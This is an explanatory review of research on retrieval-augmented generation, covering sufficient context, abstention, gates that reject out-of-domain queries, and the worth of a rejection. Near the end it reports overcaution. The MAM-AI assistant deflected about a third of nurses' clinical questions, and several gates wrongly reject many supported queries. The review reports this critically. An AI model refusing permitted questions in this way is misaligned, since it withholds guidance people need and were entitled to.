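They first built an automatic labeller. People labelled 115 deliberately hard pairs of questions and contexts from four public question sets. The context often contained a name from the question but not the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs, compared with 87% without the example. They prompted it to list the smaller questions that lead to the answer, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and to answer each one before giving a verdict. With only 115 pairs, the labeller's true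 accuracy with the example could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

They then used the labeller on three datasets:

- **FreshQA** has questions whose answers change over time. Joren and colleagues used 452 of them, with text from web pages that the dataset's creators had chosen to support the answers. The labeller rated 77.4% of the contexts sufficient.
- **MuSiQue** has questions that require combining two to four facts. Each of the 500 sampled questions came with 20 snippets of text, and the labeller rated 44.6% of the contexts sufficient.
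- **HotPotQA** has questions about Wikipedia, some of which require combining facts. A dense retriever supplied five passages for each of 500 questions. About 44% of the contexts in the part of the dataset they sampled were sufficient.

FreshQA also contains questions with false premises, which Joren and colleagues left out, so their results say little about premise denial.

A language model compared each reply with the reference answers and classified it as correct, wrong or an abstention. The table gives the percentage of correct replies, first with sufficient context and then with insufficient context.

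| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Every model did better with sufficient context, but none came close to 100%, so better retrieval alone would not have removed the wrong answers. All four models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

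With insufficient context, the models gave wrong answers in many cases where they should have abstained, though how often depended heavily on the questions. Joren and colleagues also tested five models on the 115 human-labelled pairs, 52 of which had insufficient context. On these 52, every model abstained more often than it gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o abstained on 61.5% and was wrong on 15.4%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on 50.0% and was wrong on 40.4%. With only 52 pairs, each reply changes a model's rate by about two percentage points.

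### Do passages make a model less willing to abstain?

Joren and colleagues report that abstention rates fell when models were given retrieved passages, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The December 2024 and April 2025 versions of the paper give the same figures. The drop suggests that retrieval encourages overconfidence, but the figures need careful interpretation.

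A lower rate of abstention is often an improvement. Gemini's 100% abstention rate comes from FreshQA, where a model without passages has good reason to decline questions about recent events. Once it received web pages that answered 77.4% of the questions, it should have abstained far less. If its 18.6% abstention rate also comes from FreshQA, it is close to the 22.6% of questions with insufficient context. But Gemini didn't abstain on all of those questions, since it answered 41.2% of them correctly.

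Claude's 52% abstention rate is too high to be consistent with its correct rates if both cover all questions. Combining the correct rates with the share of sufficient contexts gives about 64% correct answers on FreshQA, 55% on MuSiQue and 51% on HotPotQA, which leaves less than 52% of the questions on each dataset for abstention. The abstention figure may describe only some of the questions, or a different run.

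Mistral 7B, a small open model, was an exception in the paper. Adding retrieved passages lowered its abstention rate on MuSiQue from 29.8% to 11.8% but raised it slightly on HotPotQA, from 7.6% to 9.2%. Its wrong answers became less common on both datasets, falling from 63.6% to 59.4% on MuSiQue and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotPotQA.

In Google's own summary of the research, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any context and to 66.1% with insufficient context. Most of this increase may well be real, but the first figure covers a whole dataset, while the second covers only the questions for which the passages were insufficient, which may be harder. A cleaner test would give a model the same questions twice, once without context and once with the insufficient passages.

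Joren and colleagues suggest that any passages may raise a model's confidence, and Rashtchian and Juan write that additional context "seems to increase the model's confidence". This is a reasonable conjecture, but they don't test it by comparing a model's confidence with and without passages. The scoring argument doesn't explain the change on its own, because all-or-nothing grading favours a guess in both conditions. A full explanation would also need a factor that changes when passages are added, such as the model's estimate of its chance of being right.

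### Right answers from insufficient passages

The paper's headline figure is that models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases with insufficient context. In the table above, Gemini, GPT-4o and most of Claude's results fall within this range, but Claude scored 33.3% on FreshQA, and Gemma scored 6.9% and 10.1% on two of the datasets.

Joren and colleagues read through such cases and sorted them into eight types. In the simplest, the model gave the right answer even without any passages. Two other types are yes-or-no questions and questions with a short list of options, where a guess has a fair chance of being right.

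Three types involve questions that require several steps. In the first, the passages contain part of the chain and the model infers the rest. One example is the question of who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages state that it is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. In the second, the passages supply one step and the model supplies a missing fact from its weights. For a question about the role that an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*, the passages list the film's actresses but not their roles in the sitcom. In the third, the question has too many steps. For example, to find how many cyclists won all three of the women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year, the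 model has to cross-check lists of races and winners.

The seventh type is ambiguous questions. When asked for the spouse of "a cast member" of *King of the Mountain*, a model may happen to pick the cast member the question's author had in mind. The eighth type is mistakes by the labeller or by the model that graded the replies.

Joren and colleagues don't report how many cases fall into each type, and they are ambivalent about the largest cause. In the main text, they describe parametric knowledge as only part of the explanation, and correct answers remained common after they removed questions that the model could answer without passages. But in the caption to the list of types, they attribute most of the 35% to 62% to such questions.

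The labeller's mistakes can explain only a small part of a model's score on insufficient contexts. The labeller's published precision and recall imply that about 4 of the 53 contexts it rated insufficient (roughly 8%) were sufficient. If the same share applied to the larger datasets and a model correctly answered 85% of the questions with mislabelled contexts, mislabelling would add about six percentage points to its score.

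The types differ greatly in how far a user could check the answer. The passages for *Mickey's Safari* contain most of the evidence, and a reader could supply the rest, whereas the passages contain no evidence for a lucky coin-flip guess. Both count equally as correct answers. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would remove both, which is why Joren and colleagues' method combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence.

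### Related passages that lack the answer

A retrieved passage about blood thinners that doesn't answer the question might do more harm than no passage, because the model can use it to build a wrong answer. Researchers can test this by adding or changing passages while keeping the question fixed. If the model answers correctly before the change and wrongly after it across many questions, the change is the likely cause. This is stronger evidence than comparing questions that happened to get good passages with others that got bad ones.

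*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which adding irrelevant sentences to school mathematics problems led models to make errors. The problems were still fully solvable, so missing information can't explain the errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model does when the answer is absent.

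Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) studied the question for retrieval in *The Power of Noise*. They distinguished the "golden" document, which contains the answer, from other documents that a retriever might return. Like other researchers, they found that passages without the answer can mislead models. Joren and colleagues point out that the experiment treats any document without the answer as irrelevant.

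That shortcut is imprecise. On the 115 human-labelled pairs, a simple check for the reference answer in the context agreed with the human labels 80.9% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that about 61 contexts didn't contain the reference answer, but about 15 of those were still sufficient. A context may give the answer in other words, or give facts from which a reader can work it out. About 7 other contexts contained the reference answer but were insufficient, as when the right name appears in a sentence about something else. An experiment that relies on matching text will therefore misclassify some supported answers and some unsupported ones.

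Later experiments in *How Easily Do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examined questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval but answered differently when given retrieved text. Lack of knowledge can't explain these errors, since the model had already given the right answer. But the experiments leave out questions that the model can't answer correctly on its own, which matter most for an internal knowledge base.

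Passages without the answer can also help. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2024) found many questions that a model answered correctly with retrieved passages and wrongly without them, even though the passages didn't contain the answer. This matches the fragments and partial chains that Joren and colleagues describe. A passage's similarity to the query therefore doesn't show whether it will mislead the model or help it recall the correct answer.

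### Passages, parametric knowledge and confidence

When the passages disagree with what a model learned in training, its answer shows which source it followed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) created such conflicts in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. In some passages they replaced the correct name with a wrong one, and for others they had a language model write a new text supporting the wrong name. A similar test of the vaccine assistant would change "eight weeks" to "eleven weeks" in the leaflet. The assistant's answer must then come from the leaflet if it replies "eleven weeks" and from somewhere else if it replies "eight weeks".

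Engineers of a RAG system usually want the model to follow the retrieved passage. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam et al., 2025) defines a faithfulness hallucination as a response that doesn't match the supplied context, and its subtitle gives the example of a context in which "the Moon is made of marshmallows". A faithful model would repeat that claim, just as a faithful vaccine assistant would repeat an outdated age limit. In the lithium question, the passages can't conflict with what the model learned in training, because they make no claim about lithium. A model could follow every passage in a conflict test and still answer the lithium question from its weights.

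Tests of this kind show which source a reply came from, but not how the model arrived at it. Interpretability research studies the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that activations contain signals that help predict whether a statement is accurate and how uncertain the model is. But a signal that researchers can detect doesn't necessarily influence the reply. To test whether it does, they have to change the activations directly and see whether the model abstains more or less.

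*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) asks how confidence relates to the decision to abstain. Its researchers measured a model's confidence on 1,000 questions, then asked the same questions again and this time allowed the model to abstain. They modelled the chance of abstaining as

$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{Conf} + \beta_D\,\text{Diff})$$

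where Conf is the model's confidence, Diff is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The three $\beta$ values come from fitting the formula to the data. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at a confidence of

$$\text{Conf} = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D\,\text{Diff}}{\beta_C}$$

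An extended version of the formula adds retrieval scores and sentence embeddings to test whether abstention depends on how accessible the knowledge is or on the question's topic, rather than on confidence. A fitted formula shows which quantities vary together, but showing that one causes another requires an intervention, as it does for a signal in the activations.

The formula makes the conjecture about passages and confidence more precise by separating two ways that passages could reduce abstention. Suppose a model answers when its confidence is above 0.7, and its confidence about lithium is 0.5 without passages. The blood-thinner passages might raise its confidence to 0.8. Or they might leave its confidence at 0.5 and lower the threshold to 0.4, perhaps because training has taught it that a prompt with documents calls for an answer. The user sees the same unsupported reply in both cases,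 but a better estimate of confidence would help only in the first, because in the second the estimate was already right.

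## First view: test the query against the knowledge base before answering

A generator that tends to answer whenever it receives documents will probably answer the lithium question too. On the first view, the system should check whether the knowledge base can support an answer before the generator writes one. A detector outside the generator, called a gate, scores each query against the knowledge base and rejects those that look unsupported. For a rejected query, the user gets a fixed message instead of a fluent reply that someone would have to check.

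A gate can run with very little computation. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues want one light enough to run on every query, and they argue that asking a language model to judge each query is too slow and expensive. A gate is also easy to audit because it compares a score for each query with a cut-off. The health agency can log both numbers, look up why the assistant refused a particular user, and test a new cut-off on last month's queries before adopting it.

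Some gates are very simple. The protein archive's topic check, in *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, reuses a language model the system already runs for another step. *A2RAG* (2026) compares the query with summaries of the knowledge base and lets it through if the highest similarity reaches a threshold. Similarity mostly reflects topic, so this gate mainly helps against far out-of-domain queries. As a later safeguard, the archive's prompt instructs the generator to say when the passages are insufficient, and *A2RAG* checks the finished answer against its sources.

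Any gate that uses scores needs a threshold. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) describes a router that compares each query with sets of valid and invalid examples, and calls choosing the threshold the key challenge. Raw similarity scores aren't comparable between queries, so an engineer who picks 0.5 by hand can't know how many valid queries the gate will refuse. Li and colleagues choose the threshold with a statistical test, which fixes that number in advance.

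### A significance test for each query

The test starts from queries that the knowledge base is known to support. Suppose the agency's staff collect 999 questions and confirm that the leaflets answer each one. The gate computes a number $t$ for every question, the test statistic, which is higher the further the question seems to lie from the documents. When a new query $q$ arrives, the gate computes $t(q)$ and counts how many of the $N$ known questions score higher. Li and colleagues turn the count into a p-value:

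$$p(q) = 1 - \frac{1 + \#\{i : t(q_i) \le t(q)\}}{1 + N} = \frac{\#\{i : t(q_i) > t(q)\}}{1 + N}$$

If 30 of the 999 known questions score higher than the lithium question, its p-value is 0.03. If none scores higher than the tax question, its p-value is zero. The gate rejects every query whose p-value is at or below a chosen level $\alpha$, commonly 0.05.

This procedure, a goodness-of-fit test, limits false refusals. If new supported queries come from the same distribution as the known ones, each is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the gate rejects about 5% of them. The printed formula rejects slightly more than 5%. With 99 known questions, the count can be anything from 0 to 99, and the six values from 0 to 5 all give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the true rate is 6%, compared with 5.1% for 999 questions. The bound applies only to supported queries and doesn't guarantee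 how many unsupported ones the gate will catch.

Li and colleagues tried seven statistics, most of them computed from the similarities $s_1, \dots, s_k$ of the 32 nearest passages. The simplest is the highest similarity with its sign reversed. Two others need a formula:

$$t_{\text{energy}} = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{entropy}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} P_i \log P_i, \quad P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

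Energy is low when the passages are very similar to the query. Entropy measures how evenly the similarity is spread over the passages and is highest when all 32 are equally similar to the query. The remaining statistics are the similarity of the 32nd passage, the average similarity of all 32, and two different combinations of the separate p-values for each rank.

Few organisations have a thousand confirmed questions on the day they launch an assistant. Li and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 write questions and answers from the passages and used those questions as the reference set. The bound on wrongly rejected queries is then no longer guaranteed, because real users may ask in ways that the model didn't imitate. This did little damage in their tests, where the published error rates for energy imply that a nominal 5% level rejected about 5.5% of supported queries on one collection and 0.7%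 on the other. However, a cut-off that rejects fewer supported queries also lets more unsupported ones through.

The supported queries in those tests came from medical exams and research abstracts. Synthetic questions from GPT-3.5 are worded much more like a leaflet than a user's question such as "how long til i can get jab no 2". An agency that calibrated its gate on synthetic questions could therefore refuse far more than 5% of users who write this way.

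### Far queries and near ones

Li and colleagues tested the gate on two knowledge bases, one of 18 medical textbooks and one of abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Each trial used 300 queries they classed as supported and 300 as unsupported. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsupported query gets a higher $t$ than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the results for maximum similarity, energy and entropy, in that order.

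| Queries classed as unsupported | Textbooks | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, far) | >0.99 / >0.99 / 0.97 | >0.99 / >0.99 / 0.75 |
| WikiQA (general web questions, far) | >0.99 / >0.99 / 0.96 | >0.99 / >0.99 / 0.73 |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams, near) | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.74 / 0.73 |
| MMLU (medical subjects, near) | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.69 / 0.67 |
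| BioASQ (biomedical research, near) | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.58 / 0.58 |

Detecting far queries is almost a solved problem on these collections. At the 5% level, energy caught more than 99% of the general-knowledge questions in TruthfulQA, even with synthetic reference queries. Near queries are much harder to detect. If the scores of supported and unsupported queries followed bell curves of equal width, a gate with an AUROC of 0.86 and 5% false refusals would catch only about 45% of unsupported queries. With an AUROC of 0.66, it would catch about 14%.

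The near results are hard to interpret because the labels depend on where a question came from. Li and colleagues count questions from one US medical exam as supported by the 18 medical textbooks and every other question set as unsupported. But the textbooks surely answer some of the medical questions in MMLU, and a collection of biomedical abstracts probably answers many of BioASQ's questions about biomedical research. When the gate lets such a query through, the test counts a correct decision as an error. The labels also conflict with Li and colleagues' definition, under which a query is out-of-knowledge only if no document could help.

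One of their side experiments adds to this suspicion. They asked GPT-4 to rate how relevant the retrieved textbook passages were to each query. Using those ratings to distinguish PubMedQA's questions, classed as unsupported, from the supported ones gave an AUROC of 0.21. Li and colleagues attribute this to language models' weakness at giving accurate numerical scores. But random scores would give about 0.5, so the ratings did carry information: GPT-4 usually rated the passages as more relevant for the queries labelled unsupported. GPT-4 may have consistently misjudged relevance, or the textbooks may have contained useful material for those queries. A person would have to read the passages to find out.

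Detection also depends on the encoder. Among six embedding models, MedCPT, trained on PubMed search logs, gave the most accurate answers to the US exam questions but was the worst at detecting unsupported queries. Li and colleagues suggest that training on one field weakens a model's ability to recognise questions from outside it, since MedCPT did worse on everyday questions than on PubMedQA's research questions. An agency that picks its encoder by answer quality could therefore end up with poor detection. It could use a second encoder for detection alone, but would then have to embed every query twice.

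### The level of the scores and their shape

Entropy was the weakest statistic for far queries. On PubMed, it detected only 9.3% of the TruthfulQA questions at the 5% level, while maximum similarity detected 99.6%.

One possible explanation is that entropy discards the absolute level of the scores. Suppose a supported query has similarities of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, and the tax question has 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18. Both have the same entropy because the difference of 0.40 cancels, as it does in the training loss. Their energies are −1.70 and −1.30, so a cut-off between those values separates the queries. When scores are this close together, energy depends almost entirely on the average similarity, which is probably why the AUROCs of those two statistics never differ by more than 0.002 in Li and colleagues' results.

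But entropy also discards the level of the scores on the textbooks, where it separated far queries with an AUROC of at least 0.96. So the shape of the scores must have held a useful signal on the textbooks that was largely missing on PubMed. The size of the collection may be the reason. Among millions of abstracts, a well-supported query may have 32 passages that are all about equally close, so its scores look as flat as those of an unsupported query. This would fit with another result on the textbooks, where raising the number of passages from 8 to 64 improved entropy's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.95, presumably because the longer list reached passages that were further away. Repeating the PubMed test with a much longer list would show whether flat scores are the cause.

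More recent work finds that how the retrieval scores are distributed is a better signal than how high they are. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested how well the scores of 11 retrievers on 28 datasets predict whether the results include at least one relevant document. On the complex questions of BRIGHT, the top score gave AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.61. With dense retrievers, the gap between the first and last scores gave AUROCs 0.06 to 0.09 higher. When the system answered only the tenth of BRIGHT questions with the largest gaps, 74.1% of its answers were correct, compared with 65.8% for the tenth with the highest top scores and 63.5% for all questions.

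The two studies measure different failures. Retrieval benchmarks supply relevant documents for their queries, so Holdcroft and colleagues were detecting retrieval misses, whereas most of Li and colleagues' clear successes were on queries about another subject. Low similarity suggests that a query is off topic, and a flat list suggests that the retriever found nothing that stands out. Li and colleagues' table gives little support for using flat lists to detect near out-of-domain queries, such as the one about lithium, because entropy was no better than maximum similarity on any of the near sets.

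Other work develops both ideas. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) studies questions that need facts from several documents. It predicts poor retrieval from the gap between the top passage's score and the rest, the best score of a second search, and the length of the question. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) tests passages rather than queries. It identifies relevant passages in a calibration set by comparing them with reference answers, then uses their retrieval scores to set a cut-off for a "trusted" label at a chosen error rate. This method, conformal prediction, normally guarantees that the share of relevant passages that miss the label is no higher than the chosen rate, but it doesn't limit how many irrelevant passages receive the label. The guarantee also assumes that new data resemble the calibration data,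 which is unlikely to be true of out-of-domain queries.

### Testing queries in batches

An agency may care less about one odd query than about a change in what people ask. If regulators approve a new vaccine, hundreds of users may ask about it before anyone updates the leaflets. Li and colleagues extend their test to this case by comparing a batch of recent queries with a sample of supported ones. For each possible value of the statistic $t$, they compute the share of each group that scores at or below it, and they take the largest difference $D$ between the two shares. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For two groups of $n$ queries each, the test reports a change at the 5% level when

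$$D > \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(0.05/2)}{n}}$$

With 50 queries in each group, $D$ must exceed 0.27. In 500 repetitions, the test always raised the alarm when 30% of the batch came from CommonsenseQA. This is because $D$ is at least 0.30 if 15 of the 50 queries score higher than every supported query. The scores of MMLU's medical questions overlap with those of supported queries, so the test raised the alarm every time only when these questions made up at least 60% of the batch.

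The test needs large batches to detect small shifts. If 2% of queries are far out of domain and the rest are unchanged, the difference is about 0.02, and the threshold falls that low only when each group has nearly 10,000 queries. The test also responds to any change in the scores. An advertising campaign that brings in younger users could trigger it just because they use slang, even if there is no new gap in the leaflets. So an alarm is a reason for staff to read the recent queries with the lowest p-values, which is also a good way to learn what guidance to write next.

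### Principal components and neighbours

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built a different gate that learns from both supported and unsupported queries. They turn the documents into vectors of 768 numbers and apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. They keep the first 200 directions, called components, and choose a smaller number $m$ of them.

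They choose the components in one of two ways. The first keeps those that explain the most variance among the documents. The second places example queries along each component, uses a t-test to compare the averages of the supported and unsupported queries, and keeps the components with the smallest p-values. The two methods often produce different sets, because the components along which documents vary most may not help to recognise unsupported queries. In one experiment, only 4 of the 15 components chosen by t-test were among the 15 with the most variance.

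The gate then describes each new query by its position along the $m$ components. The simplest rule uses the example queries inside a ball of fixed radius around the new query. The gate accepts the new query if most of these examples are supported, and rejects it if most are unsupported or the ball is empty. Two variants replace the ball with a cube or a box. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also trained three standard classifiers on the positions: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a mix of bell-shaped clusters.

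They present the small number of components as an advantage for auditing, because a person can inspect the queries that score highest on each one. Component 3 of the COVID-19 data, for example, picks out questions about who may have the vaccine. Others are less clear. The top examples for component 180, which they label "Systemic Distrust & Irrelevant Queries", include "How many vaccines are there?" and a question about fibromyalgia, which an ordinary user might well ask. The neighbourhood rules usually need 15 components or fewer, but logistic regression and the support vector machine need well over 100, and few auditors could follow a decision that depends on so many.

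The table gives the range of accuracies across their own six methods and both ways of choosing components.

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean data, four collections | 0.81–0.99 |
| COVID-19 questions with attacks written by GPT-4o | 0.79–0.94 |
| Substance-use questions with attacks written by GPT-4o | 0.59–0.94 |
| 201 hand-labelled messages from the forum 4chan | 0.51–0.77 |

In the clean tests, the out-of-domain queries came from other domains, such as chess, cooking and film, so most were far from the subject. The attack queries were closer, but some of their labels are doubtful. For example, a health agency would probably want its assistant to answer "Do COVID vaccines install microchips?", and many leaflets on vaccine myths answer it.

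A gate trained on unsupported examples also depends on which examples its developers choose. Logistic regression trained to tell COVID-19 questions from questions in other domains reached an accuracy of 0.98 on a test of the same kind, but it rejected only about 60% of the generated attacks. The agency can't collect examples of every subject its users might raise, whereas Li and colleagues' test needs only supported queries.

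Three of the detectors in the comparison tie for the best 4chan result at 0.766, which is 154 correct decisions out of 201. This is less impressive than it looks, probably because they rejected almost every message and 154 of the messages were out of domain. Other figures support this explanation. In a test made up entirely of out-of-domain 4chan messages, the ball rule scored 0.996 and found a neighbour for only 0.4% of them. Its tuned radius was 0.01, so it accepted a query only if its examples included an almost identical one. On the mix of COVID-19 questions and generated attacks, 43.7% of queries had a neighbour. About half the queries in that test were supported, so the rule must have refused at least an eighth of the supported queries.

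### The mixture model and GPT-4o

A second experiment compared the gates with GPT-4o on 300 queries. Half were COVID-19 questions that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite with as few of the original words as possible. The other half were 4chan messages, which they treated as out of domain. They trained the mixture model on COVID-19 questions and generated attacks, and put the same two sets in GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o did not see any retrieved passages, so it also acted as a gate.

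| Gate | Supported queries accepted (of 150) | Out-of-domain queries rejected (of 150) | Correct (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, main prompt | 126 | 89 | 215 |
| GPT-4o, an alternative prompt | 137 | 73 | 210 |
| Mixture model | 134 | 48 | 182 |
| Ball rule | 73 | 98 | 171 |
| Box rule | 50 | 119 | 169 |

The mixture model let through 102 of the 150 out-of-domain queries, and its overall accuracy was 61%, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. These results don't support Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' claim that its performance was comparable to that of the strongest GPT-4o set-up, with GPT-4o's accuracy slightly higher. Leniency alone doesn't explain the gap. The mixture model accepted eight more supported queries than GPT-4o with the main prompt, but GPT-4o with the alternative prompt accepted more supported queries than the mixture model and also rejected more out-of-domain ones. Even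 the weakest of the eight GPT-4o set-ups they tried got 185 queries right. The abstract of the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026 still describes the low-dimensional detectors as "competitive" and as faster, cheaper and more interpretable than language-model judges. The claims about speed and cost are well supported.

The labels may make both gates look worse than they are. If 154 of the 201 hand-labelled messages were out of domain, nearly a quarter of 4chan messages were answerable from the knowledge base. At that rate, about 35 of the 150 were answerable, and a perfect gate should reject only the other 115 or so. Even if all its rejections were correct, the mixture model would have caught only 42% of those, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. Human raters also found replies to out-of-domain queries more relevant when the mixture model had accepted the query than when it had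 rejected it, as one would expect if some of the accepted queries were answerable.

The results on supported questions are more worrying for the neighbourhood rules. The ball rule reached accuracies above 0.9 when these questions kept their original wording, but it accepted fewer than half of those that GPT-4o had reworded without changing the subject. These gates had therefore partly learned how the supported questions were phrased, which matters because real users also vary their phrasing.

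The case for the mixture model therefore depends on its speed. It takes 26 microseconds per query, while the call to GPT-4o takes 3.2 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. The 26 microseconds don't include embedding the query. A system that uses one encoder for both the gate and the search doesn't need a second embedding, but Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used one model for their detection experiments and another for retrieval. Even with a second embedding, a local gate would be much faster than a remote call. Developers could hide the delay of a language-model gate by running it while the system retrieves passages and writes a draft, then discarding the draft if the gate rejects the query, but they would still pay for every call.

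### What a rejection is worth

Both studies test gates on equal numbers of supported and unsupported queries. Real traffic is rarely balanced, and the balance strongly affects how far anyone should trust a rejection. Let $\pi$ be the share of queries that are unsupported, $c$ the share of those that the gate catches, and $f$ the share of supported queries that it wrongly rejects. The share of rejections that are right is

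$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a very good gate catches 95% of unsupported queries and wrongly rejects 5% of supported ones. If the vaccine assistant receives 10,000 queries and 2% are unsupported, the gate correctly rejects 190 of the 200 unsupported queries but also rejects 490 of the 9,800 supported ones, so only 28% of its 680 rejections are right. If 20% of the queries are unsupported, it makes 1,900 correct rejections and 400 wrong ones, so 83% are right.

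The next table repeats the calculation for weaker gates. The second row uses the earlier estimate for an AUROC of 0.86. The last two rows use results from the 300-query test, with GPT-4o on its main prompt.

| Gate | Unsupported queries caught | Supported queries rejected | Rejections that are right, 2% unsupported | Rejections that are right, 20% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good gate | 95% | 5% | 28% | 83% |
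| Near queries, AUROC 0.86 | 45% | 5% | 16% | 69% |
| Mixture model | 32% | 11% | 6% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 16% | 7% | 48% |

At either level of unsupported traffic, most of the mixture model's rejections would be mistakes, as would most of GPT-4o's. The reworded questions were harder than usual, so both might wrongly reject fewer queries in practice. But an agency still can't tell from an AUROC or an accuracy measured on a balanced test whether the gate would help its users. It also needs an estimate of $\pi$, which it could get by having staff label a few hundred queries from its logs.

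False refusals matter even in medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone, because people ask such systems questions when they need the answers. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where help from a specialist may be hard to get. With its first prompt, the assistant deflected about a third of questions with advice such as seeing a doctor. A new prompt, which among other changes treats every clinical question as in scope, cut this to about 3% and roughly doubled the correct guidance in the answers, with almost no increase in unsafe answers. This benchmark test changed the generator's instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about gates, but it does show how much useful guidance an overcautious system can withhold.

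Defenders of gates can reply that the cut-off is adjustable. With 2% unsupported traffic, 83% of the very good gate's rejections would again be correct if it wrongly rejected only 0.4% of supported queries instead of 5%. This looks achievable for far queries, since Li and colleagues' synthetic questions produced a wrong-rejection rate of 0.7% on the textbooks with hardly any loss of detection. A stricter cut-off would reduce detection much more for near queries, because their scores overlap with those of supported ones.

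*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* proposes that, instead of refusing a query with a low score, a gate could flag it, route it elsewhere or pass it to a person. In the example with 2% unsupported traffic, the very good gate flags 680 of 10,000 queries. If a language model that takes 3.2 seconds checked only those, the average delay per query would be 0.2 seconds, and the 490 supported queries among them could still be answered. This saves money on every query the gate lets through, but it can't catch unsupported queries that the gate fails to flag. The PubMed evidence suggests these would include most of the near ones.

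## Second view: let a model that has read the passages decide

On the second view, a system should retrieve passages for every query and let a language model that has read them decide whether they contain an answer. The main argument for this is the gates' weak results on near queries. A gate measures how similar the lithium question is to the knowledge base, and the passages on blood thinners are quite similar to it. A system has to read those passages to discover that they never mention lithium. GPT-4o's modest result as a gate doesn't count against this view, because GPT-4o saw no passages in that test.

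The model also has to read the passages together, because sufficiency, as *SURE-RAG* (2026) points out, is a property of the whole retrieved set.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) provide evidence that reading the passages helps. They wrote 300 questions about items added to the video game Minecraft after their knowledge base's cut-off date, and 700 that the knowledge base answers. One of the 300 asks how many armour points "copper horse armor" gives. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, so this is a near out-of-domain query. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B answered eight (the true figure is four), but with five retrieved passages it abstained. A single round of retrieval significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. This doesn't contradict the fall in abstention that Joren and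 colleagues reported, because their rates included many questions that the passages did answer. Models don't always abstain when they have the passages, though. Qwen3 32B had them too and replied that copper horse armor isn't a recognised item and therefore gives 0 points, which is a premise denial.

To get a judgement from a model that has read the passages, developers can instruct the generator to abstain, add a separate checker, combine a checker with the generator's confidence, or train the generator to refuse.

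### An instruction to abstain

The cheapest method is one more sentence in the generator's prompt. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested it on 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. Each question came with five passages, in up to four versions:

- **Supportive:** every slot holds a passage that supports the answer. Each question has only one or two such passages, so they repeat.
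- **Degraded:** three slots hold supporting passages, and two hold passages that the retriever ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- **Missing:** all five passages rank highly and lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one supporting passage now gives a plausible wrong answer, and the other four passages lack the answer.

For example, for a question about who sang a song, the misleading version replaces "Tami Lynn" with "Anne Archer" in an otherwise unchanged passage. A clean replacement was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions. Because the question stays the same, any change in a model's behaviour must come from the passages. The three models were Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. Setiawan didn't train them further.

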